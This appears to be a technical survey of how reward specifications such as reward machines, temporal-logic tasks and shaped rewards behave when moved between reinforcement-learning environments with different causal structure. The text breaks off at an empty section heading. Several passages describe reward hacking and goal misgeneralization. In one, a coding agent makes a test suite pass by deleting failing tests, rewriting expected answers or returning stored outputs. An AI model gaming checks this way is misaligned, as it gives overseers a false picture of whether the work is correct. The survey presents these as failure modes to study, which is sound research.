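# Transferring reward specifications between reinforcement learning environments with different causal structure

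## Rewards, environments and causal structure: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a simulated figure on a grid. A *reward specification* is a formal statement of what earns reward. It can be a numerical function, a logical formula or a small automaton. People usually write one for a particular environment, but they often want to reuse it in another because the goal is the same and a good specification takes work to write.

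The second environment may work differently. For example, a door that used to open both ways may now open only one way, or the agent may no longer need a key. These are differences in *causal structure*, meaning which events cause, enable or prevent which others. Moving a specification from a *source environment* to a *target environment* with a different causal structure raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the specification still expresses what its author wanted, whether any behaviour in the target can satisfy it, and whether an agent can learn to satisfy it in a reasonable time. Answering yes to one does not settle the others. For instance, a request for coffee still expresses what the person wants in a building without a coffee machine, even though nobody there can fulfil it.

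### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

An environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $M = (S, A, p, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of possible states, and $A$ is the set of actions available to the agent. The *dynamics* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to each transition. The discount factor $\gamma$, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

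A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected discounted return, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$. It does not know the dynamics in advance, so it has to try actions to learn their effects.

Q-learning, a standard method for doing this, keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each time the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and collects a reward $r$, it shifts the entry towards what it has just observed:

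$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Once the table is accurate, the agent acts optimally by picking the action with the highest entry. The method converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair (restated in Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020, *Reward Machines*). It is also *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from steps generated by any policy, even a poor one.

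### Tasks that need memory

All of this assumes that the reward depends only on the current transition, but in many tasks it does not. Suppose the agent should bring coffee to an office, and the state records only which cell of the building the agent is in. Entering the office should be rewarded only if the agent picked up coffee earlier. The transition $(s, a, s')$ is the same whether or not it did, so a function of the transition must give both cases the same reward. Parac and Ardon (2026) describe the general pattern in *RM-VLM*: an object may be worth collecting only after the agent has met some prerequisite, or an action may yield a reward only at one stage of a task. Rewards that depend on history in this way are *non-Markovian*.

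The obvious fix is to add the missing fact to the state, here a single bit for "has coffee". *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines, which do this systematically. In this framework, an *event* is a named happening such as "coffee picked up" or "office reached". A *label* is the set of events that are true at one step, and it can contain several events or none. The *labelling function* $L(s, a, s')$ computes the label from the raw transition. An MDP together with a labelling function is a *labelled MDP*, and every walk through it produces a sequence of labels.

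A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that takes this sequence as input. It has a finite set $U$ of states, one of which is the initial state, and usually some terminal states that end the task. When it reads the label $\ell$ in state $u$, it moves to the state $\delta_u(u, \ell)$ and outputs the reward $\delta_r(u, \ell)$. This is the simple version; in the general one, each machine state outputs a reward function instead of a number. Coffee delivery needs only two non-terminal states and one terminal state. The machine stays in the first state until a label contains coffee, then moves to the second. It stays there until a label contains the office, then outputs a reward of 1 and moves to the terminal state.

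The agent now chooses its actions based on the pair $(s, u)$, which gives its place in the environment and its place in the task. Over these pairs the reward is Markovian again, so any ordinary learning algorithm applies. A machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, and larger machines can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish. That covers sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions. However, no reward machine can base its rewards on how many times the agent has visited a room if that number has no upper limit.

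### The coffee-or-soda task

*Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example that separates the task from the building in which it is performed. An agent moves in the four cardinal directions on a five-by-five grid that contains a coffee machine, a soda cell, an office and some walls. The task is to bring either drink to the office. The coffee machine malfunctions 10% of the time, and delivering bad coffee earns 0.1 instead of 1. Delivering soda always earns 1.

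In this building, the agent can reach the soda only through a one-way door, and the only other exit towards the office leads into a flower pot. The agent must avoid the pot and cannot leave that cell once it steps on it, so it never delivers a soda.

An ordinary reward machine cannot represent the unreliable coffee machine, because the same label in the same state always leads to the same next state. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, introduced *probabilistic reward machines* for such cases, in which a function $\tau(u, \ell, u')$ gives the probability of moving from $u$ to $u'$ on label $\ell$. Their office task had the same 10% failure rate, but weak coffee earned a reward of 0. Corazza and colleagues give a reward of 0.1 for it, and they define the reward on the full transition, $\sigma(u,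 \ell, u')$, so that it can depend on the random outcome.

Their machine for the task has five states:

- In $q_0$ the agent has no drink. The machine stays there, paying 0, as long as the labels contain neither coffee nor soda.
- A label with coffee and no soda moves it to $q_1$ (good coffee) with probability 0.9 and to $q_2$ (bad coffee) with probability 0.1. A label with soda moves it to $q_3$. All of these moves pay 0.
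- In $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ the machine waits until a label contains the office. It then moves to the terminal state $q_4$ and pays 1 from $q_1$, 0.1 from $q_2$ and 1 from $q_3$.

The only way to advance from $q_2$ is to reach the office, so fetching another cup from the coffee machine has no effect.

Corazza and colleagues use the label sequence {coffee, soda}, ∅, {office, coffee} as their sample input. The first label contains both drinks, and the edges to $q_1$ and $q_2$ require that soda be absent, so the machine moves to $q_3$ and outputs a reward of 0. It stays in $q_3$ on the empty label. The third label contains the office, so the machine moves to $q_4$ and outputs a reward of 1; the coffee in that label makes no difference. In the grid, the two drinks are in different cells, so no step produces the label {coffee, soda}, but the machine still has a defined response to it, as it does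 to every possible label.

For the sequence {coffee}, ∅, {office}, the machine gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.1 with probability 0.1, for an expected reward of 0.91 before discounting. Based on the machine alone, soda is the better errand when the distances are equal, but in this building it earns no reward. The machine does not include the door or the flower pot, so an agent that starts with only the machine has to discover them through many wasted trips for soda.

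### Learning for every machine state at once

Ordinary Q-learning over the pairs $(s, u)$ would solve the task, slowly. Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM, is faster because the agent can inspect the machine. After each step it can work out what would have happened had the machine been in any other state: the walk through the building would have been the same, and only the machine's move and payment would have differed. QRM therefore keeps a separate table $Q_u$ for every machine state $u$, and updates all of them after each step. With $\ell = L(s,a,s')$ and $u' = \delta_u(u, \ell)$, the update is

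$$Q_u(s,a) \leftarrow Q_u(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, \delta_r(u,\ell) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{u'}(s',a') - Q_u(s,a) \,\right]$$

If $u'$ is terminal, the term with $\gamma$ drops out. In a probabilistic machine, $u'$ follows the probabilities $\tau(u, \ell, \cdot)$.

Suppose all tables start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the agent enters the office empty-handed. The machine is in $q_0$ and the label is {office}. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the entry for $q_0$, which stays at 0. QRM also sets the entry for this move to 0.5 in the table of $q_1$, to 0.05 in that of $q_2$ and to 0.5 in that of $q_3$. The agent therefore begins to learn what to do with coffee before it has found any. The entry for $q_3$ is useless in this grid, since the agent never gets that far with a soda. Reusing the move in this way is valid because Q-learning is off-policy, and Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the tabular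 version still converges to an optimal policy.

### A language for sequences of events

A reward machine specifies a task. The papers on this subject mostly use linear temporal logic over finite sequences (LTLf) to state facts about what can happen in a building. An LTLf formula is true or false of a label sequence, and it combines events with "not" (¬), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and a few operators that refer to later steps.

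| Operator | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G ψ ("always") | ψ holds at this step and at every later one | G ¬pot: the agent never touches the flower pot |
| X ψ ("next") | there is a next step, and ψ holds there | plant → X tree: if the farmer plants the seed now, a tree has grown by the next step |
| ψ U φ ("until") | φ holds now or later, and ψ holds at every step before that | ¬pot U office: the agent reaches the office and touches no pot on the way |
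| ψ W φ ("weak until") | ψ U φ holds, or ψ holds all the way to the end | ¬office W pot: the agent does not reach the office before it touches the pot, and it may never do either |

The farmer example, in which each step is a year, comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams* (Paliwal, Roy and colleagues, 2023). The catch in the coffee-or-soda building becomes G(soda → (¬office W pot)), which means that whenever the agent picks up soda, it will not reach the office before it touches the flower pot. The sequence {soda}, ∅, {pot}, ∅ satisfies this formula because the office stays absent until the pot appears at the third step. If the third label were {office}, the formula would be false. The weak "until" (W) is essential because an agent can pick up soda and then stand still, reaching neither the pot nor the office, without breaking any rule of the building.

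The last step of a finite sequence has no next step, so X ψ is false there whatever ψ is. The formula G(plant → X tree) is therefore false of any sequence that stops in the year of planting, even if the seed is healthy. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) defines a *weak next* that avoids this problem by requiring ψ at the next step only if there is one.

### Two senses of causal structure

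A label sequence is *attainable* if some behaviour in the environment can produce it with positive probability. In one sense, an environment's causal structure is a set of constraints on which events can follow which. A rule such as G(soda → (¬office W pot)) describes part of this structure because every attainable sequence satisfies it. Paliwal and colleagues represent such rules as a temporal-logic-based causal diagram (TL-CD), a graph whose nodes are LTLf formulas.

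Causal structure in this sense is coarser than the dynamics. If the floor gets slippery and the agent's steps go astray 30% of the time instead of 10%, many probabilities change but the attainable sequences stay the same. Removing the flower pot changes the causal structure because it makes previously impossible sequences possible.

A second sense comes from causal inference. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning Is Causal*, describe the goal of causal modelling as predicting the effects of interventions. The standard tool is a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and some random noise. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which overrides its function and leaves the other functions in place. For the office, the variables might include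 the position of the flower pot, the direction of the door, and whether a free path runs from the soda to the office.

The difference between the two senses matters when somebody moves the pot. The temporal rule about soda was true of the old building but may not hold in the new one. One cannot tell from the rule alone whether it still holds, but one can work it out from a structural model that includes the pot's position and its effect on the path.

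De Giacomo and Vardi point out another limit of temporal rules in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Linear-time formulas describe the runs that happen, not those that are possible. They can state that whenever an action occurs its precondition held, but not that the action is available whenever its precondition holds. This limit matters when asking whether a task can still be satisfied in a target environment. LTLf rules can show that the agent will never deliver a soda, but they cannot express that it could deliver a coffee if it chose to.

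### Moving a specification instead of a policy

The most direct way to reuse what an agent learns in one building is to copy its policy. In the coffee-or-soda task, the policy lists a move for each combination of cell and reward machine state. It works in a building with the same walls, but in a mirror image of the building it steers the agent into walls. Transferring the *specification* instead means keeping the reward machine, connecting it to the new building and letting the agent learn a new policy there.

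Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compare reinforcement learning to programming, with the environment as the input, the reward function as the program and the policy as the output. They want one program to work on all inputs. In this analogy, policy transfer reuses an output computed for a different input, while specification transfer runs the same program on the new input.

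A specification seems likely to transfer well because it names goals rather than routes. The coffee-or-soda machine refers to coffee, soda and an office, but not to cells, walls or doors. The formula ¬bad U goal, which means "avoid bad states until you reach the goal", doesn't describe the environment's layout either. Plain numerical rewards look less promising, and Littman and colleagues observe that their values often need to change when the environment changes. Corazza and colleagues treat probabilistic reward machines as task specifications that people may want to transfer to a new environment "while preserving the overall goal", but add that these machines are hard to modify by hand.

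Somebody usually has to build the labelling function by hand for each environment, often with access to the environment's internal state. Parac and Ardon reduce this work by having a language model write the reward machine from a description of the task and a vision-language model supply the labels from images. The labels are sometimes wrong, so their agent keeps a probability distribution over machine states instead of assuming it is in a single one. The generated machines also include physical preconditions of the environment to guard against labelling errors. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, one mistaken "drawer open" label cannot complete the task. This is sensible within one environment, but it makes the specification depend on a fact about that environment. In a room where the drawers have no locks, the same machine could fail to register that the task is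 complete because it still requires the unlocking step.

The coffee-or-soda machine also contains a fact of this sort. Its rewards of 1 and 0.1 reflect what the task's author cares about, but its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 describe one particular coffee machine and would have to change for an office with a more reliable one.

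## How a change in causal structure breaks a specification

The coffee machine's failure rate is visible in the coffee-or-soda machine, so somebody can find it and change it. Most of the facts that a specification takes from its source environment are harder to find, because the author relied on them without writing them down. When the environment changes, the specification can fail in five ways, which need different repairs. A rewarded route may become impossible. A new precondition may appear that the instruction does not mention. A rewarded event may stop being a reliable sign of the goal. The agent may become able to cause a harm that the reward ignores. Numbers that gave the right preference under the old probabilities may give the wrong one under the new probabilities.

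### Routes that no longer exist

Suppose someone wrote the coffee-or-soda machine for an open-plan building where the agent could carry either drink to the office. The target is the building Corazza and colleagues describe, in which a one-way door and a flower pot cut the soda off from the office. The label sequence {soda}, ∅, {office} earned a reward of 1 in the source, but no behaviour in the target can produce it. Here, a route is blocked when the specification rewards a label sequence that the agent could produce in the source but cannot produce in the target.

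The reward machine still ranks the outcomes as its author wants. Delivering a soda would still earn a reward of 1, but it is no longer possible. The best the agent can do is deliver coffee, which completes the task but does not earn the full reward. If the coffee machine disappeared as well, every policy would earn 0 and therefore be optimal. An agent that keeps receiving 0 cannot tell from the rewards whether delivery is impossible or whether it has not yet found a way to deliver.

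A QRM agent learns a value for entering the office with a soda, but that value never spreads back to the soda cell because no sequence of steps leads from there to the office. The blocked route therefore doesn't mislead the agent, though the agent still makes wasted trips. Corazza and colleagues reduce these trips by encoding in the reward machine that the route is blocked.

### Preconditions that the instruction leaves out

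In another target building, the office is locked and the key hangs at reception. The reward machine ignores keys, so the sequence {key}, {coffee}, {office} earns the full reward. The specification is still correct and satisfiable, but it no longer lists everything the agent has to do.

Xu and Fekri (2022), in *A Framework for Following Temporal Logic Instructions with Unknown Causal Dependencies*, study tasks that a person writes as temporal logic formulas without knowing all the dependencies in the environment. In this setting, a robot that pursues only the subgoals in the formula gets stuck. Their agent learns the missing preconditions from experience and plans with them.

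Without such help, the locked door makes learning harder in two ways. First, the agent has to find the key by chance, since picking it up earns no reward and does not advance the reward machine. QRM cannot help with this step, because it reuses experience across states of the machine and the machine has no state for holding a key. Second, if the environment's state records only the agent's cell, the same move at the office door sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, depending on whether the agent visited reception earlier. The dynamics are no longer Markovian in that state, so the convergence guarantee for QRM no longer applies unless someone adds the key to the state or to the machine.

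A missing precondition can also make a task impossible. If the specification forbids the agent from entering reception, the agent cannot open the office without breaking that ban.

### Signs that come apart from the goal

A labelling function can only use what it can detect. Suppose it reports the event "coffee" whenever the coffee machine beeps. This works in the source building, where the machine beeps only when it has filled a cup. In the target building, the machine also beeps at the end of its cleaning cycle, so an agent can start the cleaning cycle, wait for the beep and carry an empty cup to the office for the usual reward.

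The specification breaks because the beep used to have one cause and now has two, and the author only cared about one of them. Feasibility and learning are not the problem, since the agent can produce the rewarded sequence and may learn to do so sooner than it would have learned to fetch coffee.

A developer who rewards a coding agent for making a test suite pass is using the tests as a sign of correct code. This works reasonably well while the agent can change only the program. If it can also edit the test files, it can make the suite pass by deleting a failing test or rewriting the expected answer. The reward function is the same in both settings, and only the agent's write permissions differ. Making the test files read-only prevents this, although the agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.

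### Harms that could not occur before

Suppose the source building had no flower pots, and the target has several along the shortest path to the office. Unlike the pot in the original grid, these break when the agent hits them but do not stop it. The reward machine gives a reward of 1 for delivering the soda, whether the agent breaks three pots or none. With any discounting, the agent prefers the shorter path through the pots.

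Here the agent does achieve the goal of delivering the drink, but it breaks pots as a side effect. In the source building, a reward that penalised broken pots and one that ignored them would have produced the same behaviour, so the author never considered whether pots mattered.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this last observation. The method treats the reward that a designer writes, called the *proxy*, as evidence of what the designer wants. Its central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. The proxy's ranking of situations that never arose in training is therefore weak evidence of what the designer wants.

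The model uses rewards that are weighted sums of features. A path $\xi$ has a vector of feature counts $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and earns $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the weights the designer wrote down and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The probability of writing $\tilde w$ is then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

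The expectation is the true reward an agent earns on average in training when it follows the proxy. The parameter $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives a probability distribution over $w^*$ given the proxy.

No path in the source building touches a flower pot, so the pot count is zero for every proxy the designer could have written, and the true weight on pots drops out of the formula. The agent learns from the proxy how the designer values the things the source contained. If its prior treats the weights as independent, its belief about the pot weight doesn't change, so it stays uncertain about that weight.

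The exact calculation is intractable because it normalises over all possible proxies, each of which poses a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One samples a finite set of proxies. The other computes how an agent would behave under the proxy in training, treats this behaviour as an expert demonstration, and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations.

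"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a gridworld called Lavaland, which has grass, dirt, target cells and lava. The true objective is to reach the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The designer writes a proxy reward for a training map without lava, and the agent then acts on a map with lava. In two of the four test conditions, the agent has a separate feature for each type of terrain. In the other two, it has only raw observations whose distribution depends on the terrain, and the designer never built a lava detector.

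An agent that follows the proxy literally drives straight through the lava, while an agent that plans cautiously under the inferred distribution goes around it. The experiments also include a case where an indicator of the goal stops being reliable. Two sensors always agree in training, but on the test map one sensor reads some cells as the target and the other reads them as grass. The literal agent heads for these cells because its proxy relies on the wrong sensor, while the cautious agent goes to a target that both sensors confirm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approach substantially outperforms the literal reading of the reward.

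These are small gridworlds, and the result depends on caution as well as inference. The agent avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar, and it would treat a harmless new carpet the same way. If the carpet covered every path to the office, the agent would have to take the risk, give up or ask somebody. The method also requires a description of the training environment, so a reward function transferred without one lacks some of the information needed to interpret it.

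### When the reward is right but the learned goal is wrong

An agent can also pursue the wrong thing when the written reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but no longer reliably collected the coin.

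This is called *goal misgeneralization*, which Shah et al. (2022) define for learning systems in general. In the new setting, the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits a different goal. If the system lacks those capabilities, they call it a capability generalization failure. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), goal misgeneralization happens only if the training environment is too uniform or some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training but not later.

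Suppose the reward in the office example depends on a sensor that detects real coffee in the cup, but the agent has learned to walk to the office whenever it hears the beep. In the target building, it sets off with an empty cup and earns nothing. The specification needs no repair here. If the agent keeps learning after the transfer, the same reward will discourage the mistake, whereas an agent that has stopped learning will keep making it. This is one reason to transfer a specification instead of a finished policy.

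Better knowledge of the environment does not necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. Improving its world model would probably make it less clumsy in new situations. But if its reward model is biased, the improvement could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

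### Numbers that depend on the old probabilities

Suppose the author wants to maximise the agent's chance of reaching the office, and encodes this as a reward of 1 on arrival with a discount factor of 0.95. The agent can take a corridor, which needs 10 steps and always works, or a shortcut across a wet floor, which needs 2 steps and works with probability $p$. If the agent slips, the episode ends. The two routes are worth

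$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.599 \qquad \text{and} \qquad p \cdot 0.95^{2} \approx 0.903\,p$$

The shortcut is worth more than the corridor once $p$ exceeds $0.95^8$, or about 0.66. If the shortcut works half the time in the source building, the agent takes the corridor and nobody notices a problem. If the target building has a drier floor and the shortcut works 80% of the time, the agent takes the shortcut, because its value is 0.722 and the corridor's is 0.599. The agent's chance of arriving then falls from 100% to 80%, even though the floor is better. A closed door that lengthens the corridor to 30 steps would also lower the threshold for $p$ to 0.24.

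Changing the discount factor or adding a penalty for slipping moves the threshold but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shortcut has the higher expected return when $p$ is above about 0.92. A penalty $c$ for slipping keeps the agent in the corridor only if it is larger than $(p - 0.663)/(1 - p)$, which is about 0.7 when $p$ is 0.8, 2.4 when $p$ is 0.9 and 33 when $p$ is 0.99. This bound grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so no fixed penalty works for every $p$ below 1.

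This is a failure only because the author wanted to maximise the chance of arrival. Someone in a hurry might accept an 80% chance of arriving if it saved eight steps, and the discount factor would then be part of what they wanted.

Littman and colleagues give an example in which no penalty works. The task is to reach a goal without ever touching a bad state. One action passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. The other avoids that state, but with probability $p$ the agent slips into a bad state that it can never leave. The second action is always better for the task, since the first is certain to fail. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty $r$ for each step in a bad state, the agent prefers the second action when $r(1 - 5p) > 0.8p$. At a slip probability of 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. At 0.3 no penalty is enough,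 because the expected penalty from the risk of being stuck forever is larger than the penalty for one certain step, and raising $r$ increases the difference.

The specification fails because the reward penalises every visit to a bad state, while the task only distinguishes between no visits and at least one. A machine that records whether the agent has already touched a bad state can apply the penalty only once. GLTL, the temporal logic that Littman and colleagues propose, adds this memory, and under its formula for the task, the second action is better at every $p$ below 1. But it does not solve the problem of the two routes. Operators in GLTL expire with a fixed probability at each step, which has the same effect as discounting. If "eventually reach the office" has a 5% chance of expiring per step, the threshold for the shortcut is again 0.66.

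### Limits on translating logical tasks into rewards

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the problem is general. They consider translations that take the states, actions, labels and logical task as input, but not the transition probabilities. They require that every policy optimal for the resulting reward also be optimal for the task, whatever the probabilities are. One would want this guarantee when moving a reward between buildings that differ only in their dynamics. For the task "reach the goal", no translation into discounted reward machines can provide it.

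A building with stairs and a lift illustrates the idea of the proof. At first the stairs always lead to the office and the lift never comes, so a correct reward has to prefer the stairs by some margin. If the probabilities change so that the stairs sometimes fail and the lift comes with a tiny probability at each step, waiting for the lift becomes the better choice for the task, because an agent that waits will eventually arrive with probability 1. However, discounting shrinks any reward earned after a long wait to almost nothing, so waiting scores about the same as when the lift never came. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.95, stairs that fail half the time are worth about 0.48, while a lift that comes once in 10,000 steps on average is worth about 0.002.

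The proof does not require the reward machine to be finite, so it covers every discounted reward based on the history of the run. A small modification covers safety tasks, which require the agent to avoid something forever. Hardly anybody would wait 10,000 steps for a lift, so "maximise the chance of arriving eventually" may not capture what people want, but the translation still fails.

Averaging rewards over an infinite run works better. Alur and colleagues use a machine that pays 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. The long-run average is 1 if the agent ever arrives and 0 otherwise, so its expected value equals the probability of arriving. This correctly values the corridor at 1 and the shortcut at $p$. But an early arrival is worth no more than a late one.

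Even with average rewards, a machine that reads only labels cannot express some tasks correctly in every environment. Alur and colleagues show this for the task of repeatedly delivering coffee forever, with no requirement on how often. For any such machine, they can construct an environment in which rare but endless deliveries score lower than frequent deliveries that carry some risk of never starting.

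Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, found a way around this and settled a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. Their reward machines read the environment's states and actions directly. With that extra information, every task in linear temporal logic, and in the larger class of ω-regular tasks, can be translated into average rewards without knowledge of the transition probabilities. The drawback for transfer is that their machine has to be generated again from the formula for each new set of states, whereas a machine that reads labels can be reused in a building with different cells.

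They also prove that an agent can learn optimal policies for these tasks in the limit. However, Alur and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour on safety tasks after a bounded number of mistakes if the bound cannot depend on the transition probabilities. These tasks are extremely sensitive to small errors. An agent that stays safe with probability 0.999999 per step will almost surely fail eventually, while one that stays safe with probability 1 never will, and no fixed number of trials is enough to distinguish the two. In one of their examples, an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities produces a new optimal policy that would have satisfied the task with probability 0 before the change. Discounted rewards tolerate small errors in the estimated dynamics, which is a large part of why people use them even though they can encode the wrong preference.

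Recent work avoids the translation for tasks of the form "reach the goal". Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, present an algorithm called Quasar that learns the probability of arrival directly. It fixes the value of goal states at 1 and of failed end states at 0, and otherwise uses the Q-learning update with neither a discount nor a separate reward:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

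The values of the two routes converge to 1 and $p$. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the discount factor to shrink its errors. Chang and Bansal prove that the expected time until the episode ends can do the same, even if the agent doesn't know that time. On a standard set of benchmarks, a version of Quasar that replays each episode backwards reached the optimal value every time. It needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method, which had to estimate the transition probabilities.

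The guarantee requires that the agent cannot stay forever in any part of the environment before the episode ends. The coffee-or-soda grid fails this condition because the agent can walk back and forth between two cells. One can merge each such region into a single state, but finding the regions requires knowing which transitions are possible, and a new one-way door can change those transitions.

### One reward for several environments

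Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask when a single memoryless reward function can express a task in several environments at once. In the simplest version, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses it if it makes those policies, and no others, optimal.

For one environment, the question reduces to a linear program. Each policy has a vector $\rho$ that records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the dot product $R \cdot \rho$, so requiring acceptable policies to have higher value than unacceptable ones gives linear constraints on the reward $R$. The dynamics affect these constraints only through $\rho$, so a change in the environment changes the constraints. A single program can cover several environments with the same states and actions by combining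 all their constraints. Solving it takes polynomial time and either produces a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

Sometimes no single reward expresses a task in two environments, even though each environment has a suitable reward of its own. The proof uses two environments that can be pictured as buildings, each with two rooms and two buttons. In the first building, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. In the second building, the buttons are swapped. The agent starts in either room with equal probability, and the task is to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In the first building, this takes the agent to room 1 and keeps it there, so a reward of 1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2 expresses the task. In the second building, the same presses lead to room 2, so the rewards must be reversed.

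Abel and colleagues conclude that a designer who is unsure about the environment may be unable to write a suitable reward, but their proof covers only rewards that depend on states. A reward for the action of pressing the right button in each room would work in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar counterexamples exist for rewards that depend on actions, but do not prove it.

What should change in this example also depends on what the author wanted. If the author wanted the agent to be in room 1, the original reward is correct in both buildings, and the set of acceptable policies should change. If the author wanted those particular button presses, the reward should change. A complete wiring diagram of both buildings would not show which of these the author wanted.

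### What facts about the environment cannot supply

The beep and the flower pots raise the same difficulty. A perfect causal model of the target building would predict that the cleaning cycle sounds the beep and that the shortest path breaks three pots, but it would not include the fact that the author wanted coffee and had no interest in beeps, or how long they would wait to save a pot. The agent has to get that information from the author or from evidence about the author's earlier choices. Without it, the agent can only act cautiously.

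Blocked routes and missing preconditions are different because they leave the author's wishes intact. The agent lacks knowledge about doors and keys, and supplying it can show whether the task is possible and make it faster to learn. Out-of-date numbers can be recomputed from facts about the new building, but only if somebody has kept a statement of the task they stood for. Nobody can tell from a discount factor of 0.95 alone whether the author valued speed or just needed a number below 1.

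## Numerical rewards when the dynamics change

Many reward specifications consist only of numbers that someone wrote by hand or a program inferred from an expert's behaviour. Unlike a formula or a reward machine, these numbers do not identify the events that the author cared about. Two sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour in the source building and opposite behaviour in the target, so whether a numerical reward still expresses what its author wanted depends on which set one has.

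### Potential shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, with terminal states at zero, and replace the reward $R$ by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is *potential shaping*. The agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves. Designers use it to give hints that speed up learning, for example by assigning a higher potential to cells near the office.

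Over a whole run, the added terms cancel:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Shaping changes the return of every run from $s_0$ by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Suppose the corridor has a potential of 5, all other cells have 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Without shaping, an agent that steps into the corridor and then into the office, where it earns 1, gets a return of 0.9. With shaping, it gets 4.5 for the first step and −4 for the second, so its return is still 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9. An agent that steps into the corridor and back gets 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

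This argument does not use the transition probabilities, so potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. It is therefore harmless in transfer if two conditions hold. First, the discount factor has to stay the same. If the target uses 0.99 and the shaping terms still contain 0.9, the trip into the corridor and back lowers the agent's return by 0.45. Second, the reward has to be computed from the state the agent actually reaches.

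Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a three-state example to show what happens to a shaped reward when the dynamics change. The states can be pictured as a hall and two rooms. In the hall, button a leads to room A and button b to room B. Returning to the hall earns 1 from room A and −1 from room B. With potentials of 1 for room A, −1 for room B and 0 for the hall, and no discounting, shaping moves the rewards one step earlier, so that pressing a earns 1, pressing b earns −1, and returning earns nothing. With either the original or the shaped reward, the agent goes back and forth between the hall and room A.

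Now somebody swaps the wires, so that button a leads to room B. If the shaped reward is a table of states and actions, it has the old wiring built into it and still gives 1 for pressing a, so the agent keeps visiting room B and loses 1 each time. If the shaped reward is a function of the next state, it gives −1 for arriving in room B whichever button the agent pressed, so the agent switches to b.

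### Moving reward between the outcomes of one action

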